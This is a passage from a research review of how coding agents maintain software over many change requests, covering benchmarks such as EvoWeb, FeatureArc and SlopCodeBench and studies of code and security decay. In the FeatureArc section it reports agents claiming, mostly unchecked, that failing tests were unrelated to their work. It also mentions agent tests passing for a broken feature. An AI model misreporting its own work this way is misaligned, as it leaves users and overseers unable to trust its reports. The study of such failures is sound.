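SelfEvolve and ReqEvolve, like SELF, let the user judge whether a new feature is right. This works only if users notice when a feature is wrong. Researchers studied how people react to software that changes long before language models existed, mostly using menus. Microsoft Office 2000, for example, hid menu commands that a person rarely used and showed them again once the person used them.

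Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested three menu designs with 27 students. Each menu had room for four items at the top. In the static version, these never changed. In the adaptive version, the computer chose them based on what the student had used often or recently, and in the adaptable version, the student chose them. To make the task realistic, they took sequences of 200 selections from an office assistant's use of Microsoft Word. They replaced the commands with names of cities, drinks and occupations so that nobody could rely on knowing Word.

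The static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one. The adaptable menu was also faster than the adaptive one under some conditions, and most students preferred it overall. The static menu had an advantage, though, because the researchers had filled it with the four items the task required most often. A host doesn't usually have such good information about its users. Findlater and McGrenere also cite an earlier experiment in which an adaptive telephone directory was faster than a fixed one.

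The adaptive menu may have done poorly because people could not predict where an item would be. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) compared the effects of predictability and accuracy, where accuracy means how well the adaptation suits what the user needs. Both greatly increased satisfaction. To the researchers' surprise, accuracy had the stronger effect on performance and on how much people used the adaptive part. People may therefore tolerate some unpredictability in a program that is usually right.

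Software that a coding agent changes at a user's request falls somewhere between the adaptive and adaptable menus, because the user decides that something should change and the agent decides most of the details. In the menu experiments, people also encountered the changes directly while working, so they knew at once when they couldn't find a command. A change made by a coding agent can cause a failure that the user doesn't see, such as a physiotherapist's app never sending a patient's reminder.

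The recent MorphGUI study counted how often people reversed changes in generated software. Participants made five or six attempts per task, went back to a previous version about twice, and started over from the original calendar about once. Calò and colleagues interpreted this as a preference for gradual refinement over starting again. The counts do not distinguish reversals prompted by a model's mistake from those prompted by a change of mind.

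Participants also had a picture of the correct result in front of them, which nobody has when customizing their own software. Even so, their final calendars matched the picture by only about 70 to 75 percent. Some may have missed the remaining differences, and others may have seen them and run out of time or patience. To measure how often users notice unwanted changes, researchers could secretly add one to some of the generated versions and count how many participants report or undo it.

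### From one session to months of use

A MorphGUI session lasted 43 minutes on average. That is long enough for a participant to notice a badly placed button, but a missing reminder takes at least a day to have consequences, and an error in monthly invoices takes weeks. Small groups also miss uncommon problems. A fault that affects one user in fifty has a 70 percent chance of affecting none of 18 participants, even if it would appear within the first hour.

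Over several months, people may forget what they asked for or change their minds. Fahim and Ferrari expect that seeing a working feature will sometimes change a user's expectations. The original request then no longer reliably shows what the user wants, and a test derived from it may preserve behavior that nobody wants anymore.

Findlater and McGrenere describe a longer field study, in which people used a version of Microsoft Word with a personal interface containing only the functions they had chosen. Most managed to set it up and preferred it to Word's self-adjusting menus. But the personal interface was also much simpler, so the preference may have had little to do with who controlled the changes. The users also chose from functions that Microsoft had already written and tested, whereas a coding agent writes new ones.

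The prototypes come closest to simulating months of use in tasks where one request depends on the results of earlier ones. SelfEvolve and ReqEvolve each had a few such tasks, but the researchers scored only the newest function and did not check whether earlier functions still worked.

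## Experiments: does the application still work after many requests?

Other experiments, unlike those in SelfEvolve and ReqEvolve, retest old functions as a program changes. A coding agent receives a series of change requests for one program, each building on the agent's own earlier code, and the researchers keep running tests that the agent cannot see.

### Ten requests for one web application

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested the situation closest to the physiotherapist's. In it, 14 language models built 32 web applications, including online shops, forums and dashboards, and then made nine further changes to each.

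The requests imitate features of real websites and are worded as a customer would write them. In one request, the user of a page that collects a person's links asks to pin favorite links to the top of their group. An unpinned link should return to its old place, and the preview page should show links in the same order. The request doesn't mention files or components, but it depends on two earlier requests, one for link groups and one for the preview. The researchers recorded such dependencies but did not show them to the agent.

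After each follow-up request, another language model opens the application in a browser and runs five tests by clicking and typing. Three of them test the new feature. An integration test checks whether the new feature works with an earlier one, such as whether moving a link also changes the preview. A backward test repeats a test from an earlier request. Each test scores 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a partial pass and 0 for a failure. The agent never receives the results, and work continues regardless of them. People rechecked 300 of the scores and agreed exactly with 263.

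### A score that depends on the user's patience

The accuracy of a request is the average score of its tests. A disappointed user may give up, which a simple average over all requests would ignore, so Nukrai and colleagues imagine users with different standards. A user with standard t, a number between 0 and 1, keeps making requests as long as every result so far has an accuracy of at least t. Requests that the user never makes count as zero. The main score, called Grade, averages the outcome over all values of t.

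Suppose an application receives four requests, and their accuracies are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.

| User's standard t | Requests made | Average accuracy over all four | Share of the range of t | Contribution to Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.8 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Above 0.8 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The Grade is 0.51 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.72. A shorter calculation gives the same result. If a_r is the accuracy of request r, and m_r is the lowest accuracy up to and including request r (with m_0 = 1), then for R requests

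Grade = (a_1 m_0 + a_2 m_1 + … + a_R m_(R−1)) / R.

Here that is (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.72.

Early mistakes lower the Grade more than late ones. If nine of ten requests are perfect and one has an accuracy of 0.5, the Grade is 0.50 when the bad result comes first and 0.95 when it comes last. Weighting all standards equally is a convention, since nobody measured how patient users are. Nukrai and colleagues therefore also report results for the two extremes, a user who never leaves and a user who leaves after the first imperfect result.

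| Model | User who leaves after any fault | Grade | User who never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.208 | 0.694 | 0.897 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.164 | 0.684 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.848 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.608 | 0.859 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.098 | 0.377 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.046 | 0.162 | 0.474 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best Grade, although its lead over Kimi K3 is too small to be meaningful. Fable 5's accuracy averaged almost 90 percent, but a user who tolerated no faults would have received only about a fifth of the possible value. Average accuracy may be the relevant measure for a photo album, but the value to a user who tolerates no faults is more relevant for a calendar that sends invoices.

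Fable 5 also wrote the follow-up requests and their tests, which may have helped it, although people reviewed every sequence. The ranking hardly changed when Nukrai and colleagues replaced the browser-testing model that served as judge with models from three other companies.

The language of the requests mattered more. For five of the models, the researchers translated the requests into five other languages and left the applications in English. Only Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same in every language. GLM 5.2 scored 0.552 in English, 0.445 in German and 0.602 in Hebrew. A host that tests its agent only in English could therefore misjudge how well the agent serves people who write in other languages.

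### Where the applications failed

Connecting features was harder than building them. Nukrai and colleagues calculated the Grade separately for each kind of test. The average over eight models was 0.51 for integration, 0.55 for new functions and 0.58 for earlier functions, and all eight models showed the same order. The true gap between integration and new functions may be wider, because the browser-testing model graded integration somewhat leniently. In the sample that people rechecked, it gave both kinds an average score of 0.77, while people gave new functions 0.775 and integration 0.72.

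Among the last three requests for each application, accuracy was also lower for those that relied on more earlier features. One cause in the weaker models was duplicated data. Haiku 4.5 often gave each page its own copy of the records, so an entry added on one page never reached pages built later. The physiotherapist's calendar had a similar weakness because three separate pieces of code calculated an appointment's date.

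The relatively good score for earlier functions needs careful interpretation. Nukrai and colleagues caution that a failed backward test need not be a regression, because the feature may never have worked. A test may also pass because the agent repaired the feature while working on something else. They therefore compared each backward test with its first result. They found that 5.2 percent of the tests that had passed at first no longer passed fully, and 21 percent of those that had failed now passed. Some of these changes are probably errors by the browser-testing model.

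The applications also crashed more often as requests accumulated. Nukrai and colleagues distinguish build errors, where the code cannot be turned into a runnable program, from runtime errors, where the program starts but fails in the browser. Build errors were rare for most models. With the weakest model, 2.5 percent of requests left an application that would not build, while 36.6 percent left one with a runtime error. A host that checks only whether new code builds would miss most of those failures.

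Fable 5 crashed with runtime errors after only 0.5 percent of requests. Nukrai and colleagues observed that its failures had shifted toward wrong values and styling. They reported each kind of fault as a share of a model's failed tests. Converting those shares to failures per 1,000 tests shows which faults became rarer.

| Fault (failures per 1,000 tests) | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
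|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or build error | 2 | 23 | 26 | 45 |
| Wrong value or calculation | 18 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| Wrong styling or label | 15 | 22 | 27 | 32 |
| Missing data, page or button | 20 | 29 | 32 | 103 |

Fable 5 had about a tenth as many crashes as Opus 4.8 but slightly more wrong values. Users notice a crash immediately but may never check an invoice total. A better model could therefore reduce complaints to the host, yet the remaining errors would be no easier to find.

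### Stopping, continuing or restoring

In March the physiotherapist's agent broke the reminders. An experimenter could respond in three ways, and each would produce a different score. If they stopped the test there, the score would be five requests out of ten, even if the agent would have handled the invoices well. If they continued, the test would show how well later features work in a program that is already partly broken. If they repaired the reminders first, it would show whether the agent can add invoices to a working calendar.

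*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping with repairing. It has 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in total. Some rounds add a feature, while others correct or contradict an earlier requirement, as users do when they change their minds. The tests after each round cover everything still required.

For the multi-round score, an agent works on its own code and stops at the first failed round, so all later rounds count as zero. It gets four attempts at each task, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it. For the single-round score, the researchers replace all the earlier work with a correct solution, and then the agent gets one attempt.

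Twelve of the thirteen agents scored 22 to 40 points higher in the single-round condition than in the multi-round condition. The exception, MiMo-V2.5, usually failed in the first round of a task, before it had any code of its own to maintain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single-round score, 78.9 percent, but scored only 44.0 percent in the multi-round condition. Opus 4.7 had the best multi-round score, 54.0 percent.

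Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the condition of the agents' own code. But the stopping rule alone would produce a gap. An agent that passes each round with probability 0.8, regardless of what happened before, would score 80 percent when the researchers restore a correct program each time. In a single attempt at ten rounds that stops at the first failure, it would score only about 36 percent. Because the stopping rule lowers the multi-round score and the four attempts raise it, the published gap does not measure how much damage an agent's earlier code does.

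Agents were better at adding to a program than at revising it. In the early rounds, they passed 43.2 percent of the changes that extended the program, 31.9 percent of those that corrected it and 25.0 percent of those that contradicted an earlier requirement. A user who asks for canceled appointments to disappear and later wants some back is therefore making a riskier request than one who asks for a new color.

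*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about damaged code, from an experiment that continues after failures. It reconstructs 73 features, each with two to ten stages, from the histories of open-source projects. Ten agents built the features stage by stage, with no test results and no repairs by the researchers.

The new behavior worked in 70.2 percent of cases when the preceding stage had passed and in 22.6 percent when it had failed. Because some tasks are harder than others, FeatureArc also compared agents at the same stage of the same task. The gap remained, at 72.6 versus 29.0 percent. Weaker agents probably accounted for more of the cases with an earlier failure, but each of the ten agents also showed the gap in its own results.

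In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed its earlier mistake. It noticed the mistake in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Three language models made these judgments from records of the agents' work, and a researcher who checked 60 of the judgments agreed with 56.

The agents' own tests barely predicted whether the new behavior worked. Almost three quarters of the stages ended with those tests passing, and the new behavior worked in 52.7 percent of these stages, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages. In 321 of the 367 cases where an agent's last test failed, the agent declared the failure unrelated to its work or older than its changes, but it had checked this claim in only 23 of them. A host can check it automatically by running the same test on the previous version, much as SELF separates old security warnings from new ones.

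Testing only the latest request also isn't enough. Of 273 runs that passed the last stage, 69 failed when Wang and colleagues tested the whole feature.

### How much test results help

An agent without test results can't correct mistakes it hasn't noticed. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much longer agents can keep making changes successfully when they receive such results. The agents first built a small server, a program that stores records and answers requests from other programs. They then received up to 100 requests to modify the server, each combining five changes, such as adding a field, renaming a type of record or restricting when an order may go through. A generator produced the requests and the matching tests, so no language model had to judge the outcome.

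The researchers combined seven open models with six harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. Each combination worked through 20 sequences, and a sequence ended at the first failure the agent did not repair.

Without test results, the best combination of model and harness passed an average of 6.2 steps, counting the original server as the first. With detailed error messages and up to two retries per step, every combination improved. GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness rose from 4.5 steps to 57.0. If every step were equally risky, its chance of failing each step would have fallen from about 18 percent to a little over 1 percent.

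The content of the messages mattered more than the chance to try again. When the messages said only that some test had failed, GLM-5 passed 10.7 steps, and Qwen3.5-122B fell from 39.4 steps to 2.8. Attempts beyond the first three to five brought little improvement.

These tests are demanding, and a server that failed one could still have done most of its work. Many of the mistakes were simple. For example, agents often accepted an empty value in a required field, although the instructions forbade this and were available in the working folder throughout.

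A calendar's host could not easily give its agent equally good feedback. The StaminaBench generator contains the exact correct behavior after every change, whereas the host has only what somebody has written down. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that detailed feedback is unavailable in most situations. The physiotherapist can report that weekly patients no longer get reminders only after noticing the problem, and cannot say which piece of code reads the wrong list.

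Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, used reports closer to a customer's complaint. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in existing software projects, and twelve models tried each task in three ways. The models completed 40.3 percent of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, and 51.6 percent when the requirements arrived one group at a time. When the researchers also reported failures and allowed up to two corrections per stage, the models completed 64.1 percent.

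Asking for one thing at a time therefore did no harm overall and probably helped, although it also gave the agents more sessions. The reports were less effective for repairing a particular failure. Only 15.4 percent of failed stages became fully correct within two corrections, and 20.9 percent of successful repairs to individual requirements left another stated requirement unmet.

This is a much smaller benefit than in StaminaBench. The studies used different models and scores, so the exact reason is unclear, but the complexity of the projects probably contributed. In an existing project, the cause of a failure can be far from the place where a user sees it. In 75.3 percent of the runs that ended in failure, the agent had not tested the route a user would take, or had tested only a helper function or a stand-in. One agent confirmed that its new merging function worked, while the running program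 still used the old behavior. Mailspring's silent notification sound passed its tests for a similar reason.

The corrections also raised the average amount of text the models read and wrote by 47.2 percent. A host would pay for this extra text each time an application is adapted, so it matters whether the reports identify a fault precisely enough for the agent to repair it.

### How often working behavior breaks

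Inherited mistakes and regressions both leave a user with a broken feature, but they need different precautions. A regression test checks that a feature that worked before still works, so it can't catch one that was wrong from the beginning.

The experiments appear to disagree about how common regressions are. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported the most alarming result in *SWE-CI*. They tested 20 models on 100 tasks from the histories of real projects, with up to 20 rounds per task. In each round, one agent examined the failing tests and wrote requirements, and another changed the code. Most models broke at least one test that had been passing in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

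| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureArc (Wang and colleagues) | Runs with a complete, working feature that broke other behavior of the project | 3.3% |
| FeatureArc (Wang and colleagues) | Runs in which each stage's new behavior worked when finished but some of it failed at the end | 7.3% |
| EvoWeb (Nukrai and colleagues) | Tests that had passed and did not fully pass when repeated | 5.2% |
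| FeatureLoop (Feng and colleagues) | Requirements that had worked and failed at a later check | 11.4% |
| SWE-CI (Chen and colleagues) | Tasks in which any passing test broke at any time | More than 75% for most models |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted. For example, if each of an application's ten functions had an independent 5.2 percent chance of breaking, about 41 percent of applications would lose at least one. SWE-CI counts breaks across a project's whole test collection over up to 20 rounds, including those the agent later repairs. FeatureArc evaluates the final program, and the two rates in the table cover only runs where the new behavior had worked.

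In FeatureArc, agents usually kept a feature working once they had built it correctly, but 72.9 percent of failed later stages involved a defect from an earlier stage. In EvoCode-Bench too, the main problem in most failed rounds was a requirement the agent had missed, not one it had met and then broken. The physiotherapist's lost reminders are therefore a real danger, but a more typical one may be a travel-time block that has been slightly wrong since January and makes February's overlap warning wrong as well.

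There is less evidence that regressions become more frequent later in a sequence. Chen and colleagues found such a trend in 12 of 20 models, but about ten would show one by chance if the number of rounds made no difference. In FeatureArc, agents whose earlier stages had all passed did not become less successful at later stages. That group contains the better agents and the easier tasks, which could hide a slow decline. Still, the result suggests that a host should check thoroughly when a feature is first added, before other features depend on it.

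### Results for newer models

Some of these scores are already out of date because models change quickly. The table lists leading models from each experiment and what happened after a failure.

| Experiment | Published in 2026 | Leading models tested | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | March | Claude Opus series, GLM-5 | The agent continues with requirements based on the failing tests |
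| EvoCode-Bench | May | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | The run stops; a separate score restores a correct program |
| StaminaBench | June | GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 | The run stops, after retries if allowed |
| EvoWeb | October | Fable 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol | The agent continues without being told |
| FeatureArc | October | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | The agent continues without being told |
| FeatureLoop | October | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | The agent continues; in one condition it first gets up to two corrections |

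Newer versions have replaced all the models listed for EvoCode-Bench and StaminaBench. Sobal and colleagues tested only open models because of the cost. They estimated that testing GPT-5.5 with a single harness would have cost about $22,700. None of the six experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

Newer models generally do better, but progress is uneven. In SWE-CI, each company's later models outscored its earlier ones. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which also tracks programs over successive changes, GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3 percent of checkpoints by the strictest measure and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14.3 percent, a difference of four checkpoints out of 196.

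The main findings of FeatureArc also hold for the strongest models it tested. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6 percent of first stages but completed only 49.3 percent of whole features. GPT-6 Astra passed 67.1 percent and completed 37.0 percent. These newer models made fewer mistakes than most of the others, but after a failed stage, both still overlooked the earlier mistake about 95 percent of the time, the same as the average for all ten agents.

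### What the experiments leave out

EvoWeb's applications are simpler than most products, so tests on them miss some kinds of drift. To make the tests repeatable, Nukrai and colleagues excluded features that send messages, require a login, handle uploaded files or depend on the current date. This excludes, for example, a reminder sent the day before an appointment, because it sends a message and depends on the date.

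The applications also contain only a few invented records, and each test opens a fresh browser, so nothing a user saved earlier is there. When the physiotherapist's agent changed how the calendar stores repeating appointments, it also had to convert months of existing ones. An agent could fail at this conversion and still pass every EvoWeb test.

Months don't pass between requests in these experiments either. In EvoWeb, EvoCode-Bench and FeatureArc, the agent works in one continuous conversation and may still have access to its earlier reasoning. SELF, like many working systems, starts a new session for each adaptation. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a benchmark closer to SELF's setup, where an agent receives 20 requests for one program, each in a new conversation. Hidden tests for all earlier requests are rerun each time, and the agent receives the next request even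 if some tests fail.

Real users also wouldn't follow a fixed list of requests. They might abandon a feature, describe a fault wrongly or ask for something new because of what they have just seen. FeatureLoop comes closest to this behavior because it skips requests that the program already satisfies and reports failures. But its reports come from tests that find every failure they cover, whereas a person has to notice a problem before reporting it.

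Finally, none of the six experiments includes an adaptation envelope. EvoWeb's agents control the entire application. FeatureArc, FeatureLoop and SWE-CI start from existing projects, but they do not study a host that protects part of its code from users' changes. Such a boundary could prevent an agent from damaging the most important components, but it could also force the agent into an inferior workaround, as happened with Markdown in Mailspring.

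A host could measure both effects on a copy of its application filled with realistic old records. It would run the same sequence of requests with and without the envelope, start a new session each time, and repeat all earlier tests after every change. To separate new mistakes from inherited ones, it would also run each request once on a version in which programmers had corrected all mistakes from earlier requests.

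## Does the code itself get worse? Structure and security under repeated editing

A program can pass all its tests and still become harder to change, because tests check results and very different code can produce the same results. For example, the duplicated date calculations in the physiotherapist's calendar caused no trouble until request 10. Programmers call such postponed problems technical debt.

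An agent that starts a new session for each adaptation has to learn how the program works from the code alone. If one function handles every kind of appointment through dozens of nested conditions, the agent must work out which conditions the request affects and which ones other features rely on. Experiments such as EvoWeb measured failures in behavior, so they can't show whether the code was decaying. Other researchers have since found good evidence that it does decay, but it is much less certain whether the decay causes wrong behavior.

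### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements specify only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent must choose the internal structure. It never sees the tests.

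In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and later versions add searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version will have to rewrite much of it for the second.

None of the 15 models solved any problem completely. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8 percent of checkpoints.

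Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their first measure, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overloaded functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. In simple cases, this is one more than the number of decisions, such as "if" conditions and loops. Each function f has a complexity mass that also depends on its number of lines:

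mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a small calendar program has three functions.

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw an appointment | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Send a reminder | 6 | 36 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| Save an appointment | 12 | 49 | 12 × 7 = 84 |

Only the saving function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 84/140, or 0.60. Now suppose a user asks for a new kind of repeating appointment, which needs four more decisions. If the agent adds them to the saving function, that function might grow to a CC of 16 and 81 lines. Its mass becomes 16 × 9 = 144, and erosion rises to 144/200, or 0.72. If the agent instead writes a separate function with a CC of 5 and 36 lines, the new function's mass is 30 and erosion falls to 84/170, or 0.49, even though both programs could pass the same tests.

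The second measure, verbosity, is the share of a program's lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or copy code elsewhere in the program. A line that does both counts once. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern, 40 are copies and 10 are both, verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10)/200, or 0.40.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options, but by the last version this had become a handwritten loop with an almost identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

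### Comparison with human-written code

Code that people maintain also decays, so Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python repositories. They sampled up to 30 saved versions of each.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
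| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in levels is large and doesn't depend on how popular a repository is, but the difference in speed is harder to interpret. A step for an agent is one new set of requirements for a small program, whereas a step for a repository is the interval between two sampled versions of a program that may be very large. A few new branches change a share much more in a small program than in a large one. No human programmers attempted the 36 problems, so the experiment doesn't show how fast their code would have eroded under the same requests.

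### Instructions and feedback

A host might tell its agent to write clean code. Orlanski and colleagues tried this with a prompt that warned against overloaded functions, needless checks and deep nesting. With GPT-5.5, the prompt lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and average verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code usually started out better and then declined at about the same rate as without the prompt. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish under this prompt.

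The cleaner code was no more correct. GPT-5.5 passed all tests at only 9.2 percent of checkpoints with the prompt, compared with 14.8 percent without it. A second prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, also improved the structure and lowered that pass rate. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1 percent on average.

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), giving agents feedback on complexity as they worked removed nearly all the erosion that remained when they received only a reminder. On SlopCodeBench, total branching also fell by 14 to 21 percent for three models, so the agents had actually simplified the code. On another benchmark, two of the same models improved their erosion scores, but their branching changed by less than 4 percent.

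Agents can lower the erosion score by splitting functions. In the calendar example, an agent could split the saving function, which contains eleven decisions, into one function with five and another with six. Their CCs would be 6 and 7, and erosion would fall from 0.60 to zero, even though the program would still make all the same decisions. A host that gives its agent an erosion target should therefore also track total branching.

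Newer models have reduced wasteful code more than erosion. On the Snorkel AI leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting has a verbosity of 0.158, below the human average, but an erosion of 0.559. Raising the effort setting from medium to the highest lowers Opus 5.5's erosion from 0.700 to 0.495, but costs about four times as much per checkpoint. These scores are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether newer models' code also declines more slowly.

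### Security flaws after ten rounds

Security flaws can survive ordinary tests because those tests rarely imitate an attacker. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) examined what happens when a model repeatedly revises initially secure code. They chose ten C and Java samples in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no flaws, covering tasks such as checking passwords and building database queries.

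The researchers asked GPT-4o to improve each sample, then gave it its own result with another request, for ten rounds. They used four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions in all. After each round, they looked for flaws with analysis tools and by hand.

| What the prompts asked for | Flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| More speed or less memory | 124 | 37 |
| New features | 158 | 29 |
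| Better security | 38 | 7 |
| Unspecified improvements | 67 | 14 |
| Total | 387 | 87 |

The average number of flaws per sample rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 6.2 in the last three. In one case, the model removed a check on memory limits in the first round to make the code faster. By the seventh, it had written its own memory manager, which could use memory after releasing it. Requests for better security did the least harm, but only 27 percent of those rounds made the code more secure.

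The abstract also reports a 37.6 percent increase in critical flaws after five rounds, but the results section contains no round-by-round counts of critical flaws. The design also favors a finding of decline. The samples started with no known flaws, so the count could only stay at zero or rise. There was no testing or human intervention between rounds, and the model had to keep changing code that may not have needed it. Requests for new features, which are closest to what the physiotherapist does, produced the most flaws.

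### Do newer models show the same decline?

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java samples. In 43.7 percent of GPT-4o's editing sequences, an automatic scanner found more flaws after ten rounds than at the start. Requests for features again had the worst results, and requests for security had the best.

They then tested three other models and counted only serious flaws. These increased in 10.5 percent of sequences with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3. The lower figures don't prove that these models are safer than GPT-4o, because the GPT-4o count included minor flaws. The average number of serious flaws barely changed, and with DeepSeek-V3 it fell slightly. The experiment therefore confirms that revision can make secure code less secure, but it doesn't show that serious flaws usually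 accumulate.

Scanners also miss some of the damage. When a user asked for simpler code, one model deleted a function that checked user input. The scanner reported nothing, because the remaining code matched none of its patterns. SELF's rule against new linter warnings can miss such deletions too, since removing a safeguard doesn't always trigger a warning.

Chen and colleagues used another language model to check for such losses. With GPT-5-Nano and no protection, it found that 12.5 percent of sequences ended with more security problems than they started with. When the researchers rejected every change that raised the scanner's count, the share was 20.8 percent. If each condition had 96 sequences, as in the main experiment, the difference is 20 sequences against 12, which could be chance. The full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system, which identifies important safeguards beforehand and rejects changes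 that remove them, reduced the share to 2.1 percent. A calendar's host could protect its permission checks in the same way, provided the tool recognizes them as safeguards.

Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tested 32 models on coding tasks given either all at once or over three messages. Splitting the task reduced the share of programs that were both correct and secure. For GPT-5, that share fell from 51.4 to 34.9 percent when each message added functionality. Most of the drop occurred because fewer programs worked. Working but insecure programs rose only from 10.9 to 11.9 percent of all programs, but their share of working programs rose from about 17 to 25 percent. A host that releases only programs that pass their functional tests would be choosing from these working programs, including the insecure ones.

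Research on code written by models in one go suggests that better models alone won't remove the problem. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found that newer models are safer overall, but every model family still produces code that passes functional tests and fails security tests. The newest proprietary models did worse on some memory and integer errors. In *SecureForge* (2026), frontier models instructed to write secure code still produced vulnerable programs that passed their unit tests more than 13 percent of the time. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend rerunning security checks whenever the model changes. For a host, that includes switching its users' agent to a newer version.

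### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Developers on these projects could tidy up the code between requests, which nobody does in the laboratory.

Developers can store instructions for Cursor in a project's files, so the researchers used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with these files and at least ten GitHub stars, most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had no such files but had the same main programming language and were similar in age and recent activity.

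He and colleagues used the comparison projects and the adopters' own earlier months to estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, then subtracted this estimate from what happened. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to Cursor changes that were happening everywhere. Their method assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor, and the trends before adoption gave no evidence against this.

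Adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3 percent on average, and total code complexity by 41.6 percent. Both stayed higher for all six months that the study charts after adoption. Duplicated code did not clearly increase, unlike in SlopCodeBench.

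Much of this happened because the projects grew. A larger program has more branches and more code that a checker can flag. After the researchers adjusted for size and pace of development, Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9 percent. The 9 percent figure is the better comparison for SlopCodeBench's erosion score, which is a share and so doesn't rise automatically with size.

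Something other than Cursor might explain part of the result. A team about to start an ambitious new version may adopt a new tool at the same time, and comparing it with projects that were similarly active in earlier months would not account for those plans. The researchers also couldn't see which developers used Cursor or for how long. However, the effects were stronger where Cursor's users wrote most of the code, which would not be expected if the files merely coincided with other changes. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller.

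The gain in speed may have been brief for several reasons. He and colleagues estimate that more complex code slows later work, but complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the whole gain. They think many developers probably tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. They studied tools from 2024 and 2025, and measured complexity and warnings but not whether the programs still did what their users wanted.

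### The Kitchen Loop

A host could accept untidy code and concentrate on checking behavior. Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, takes roughly this approach and argues that, with strong enough tests, developers can treat generated code as a black box. In Roy's system, an agent acts as a user: it picks something the product is supposed to do, tries it, records what breaks and repairs it. About half of the scenarios it tries combine several features, because faults often appear where features interact.

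Models from other companies then review each repair, and an evaluator with no knowledge of the code tries it out. Roy added these steps because an agent's own tests were not enough. In one case, 38 unit tests passed for a feature that didn't work at all. The iteration ends with a regression check, a fixed set of tests for whether the product is at least as good as before. If quality measures decline, the loop pauses.

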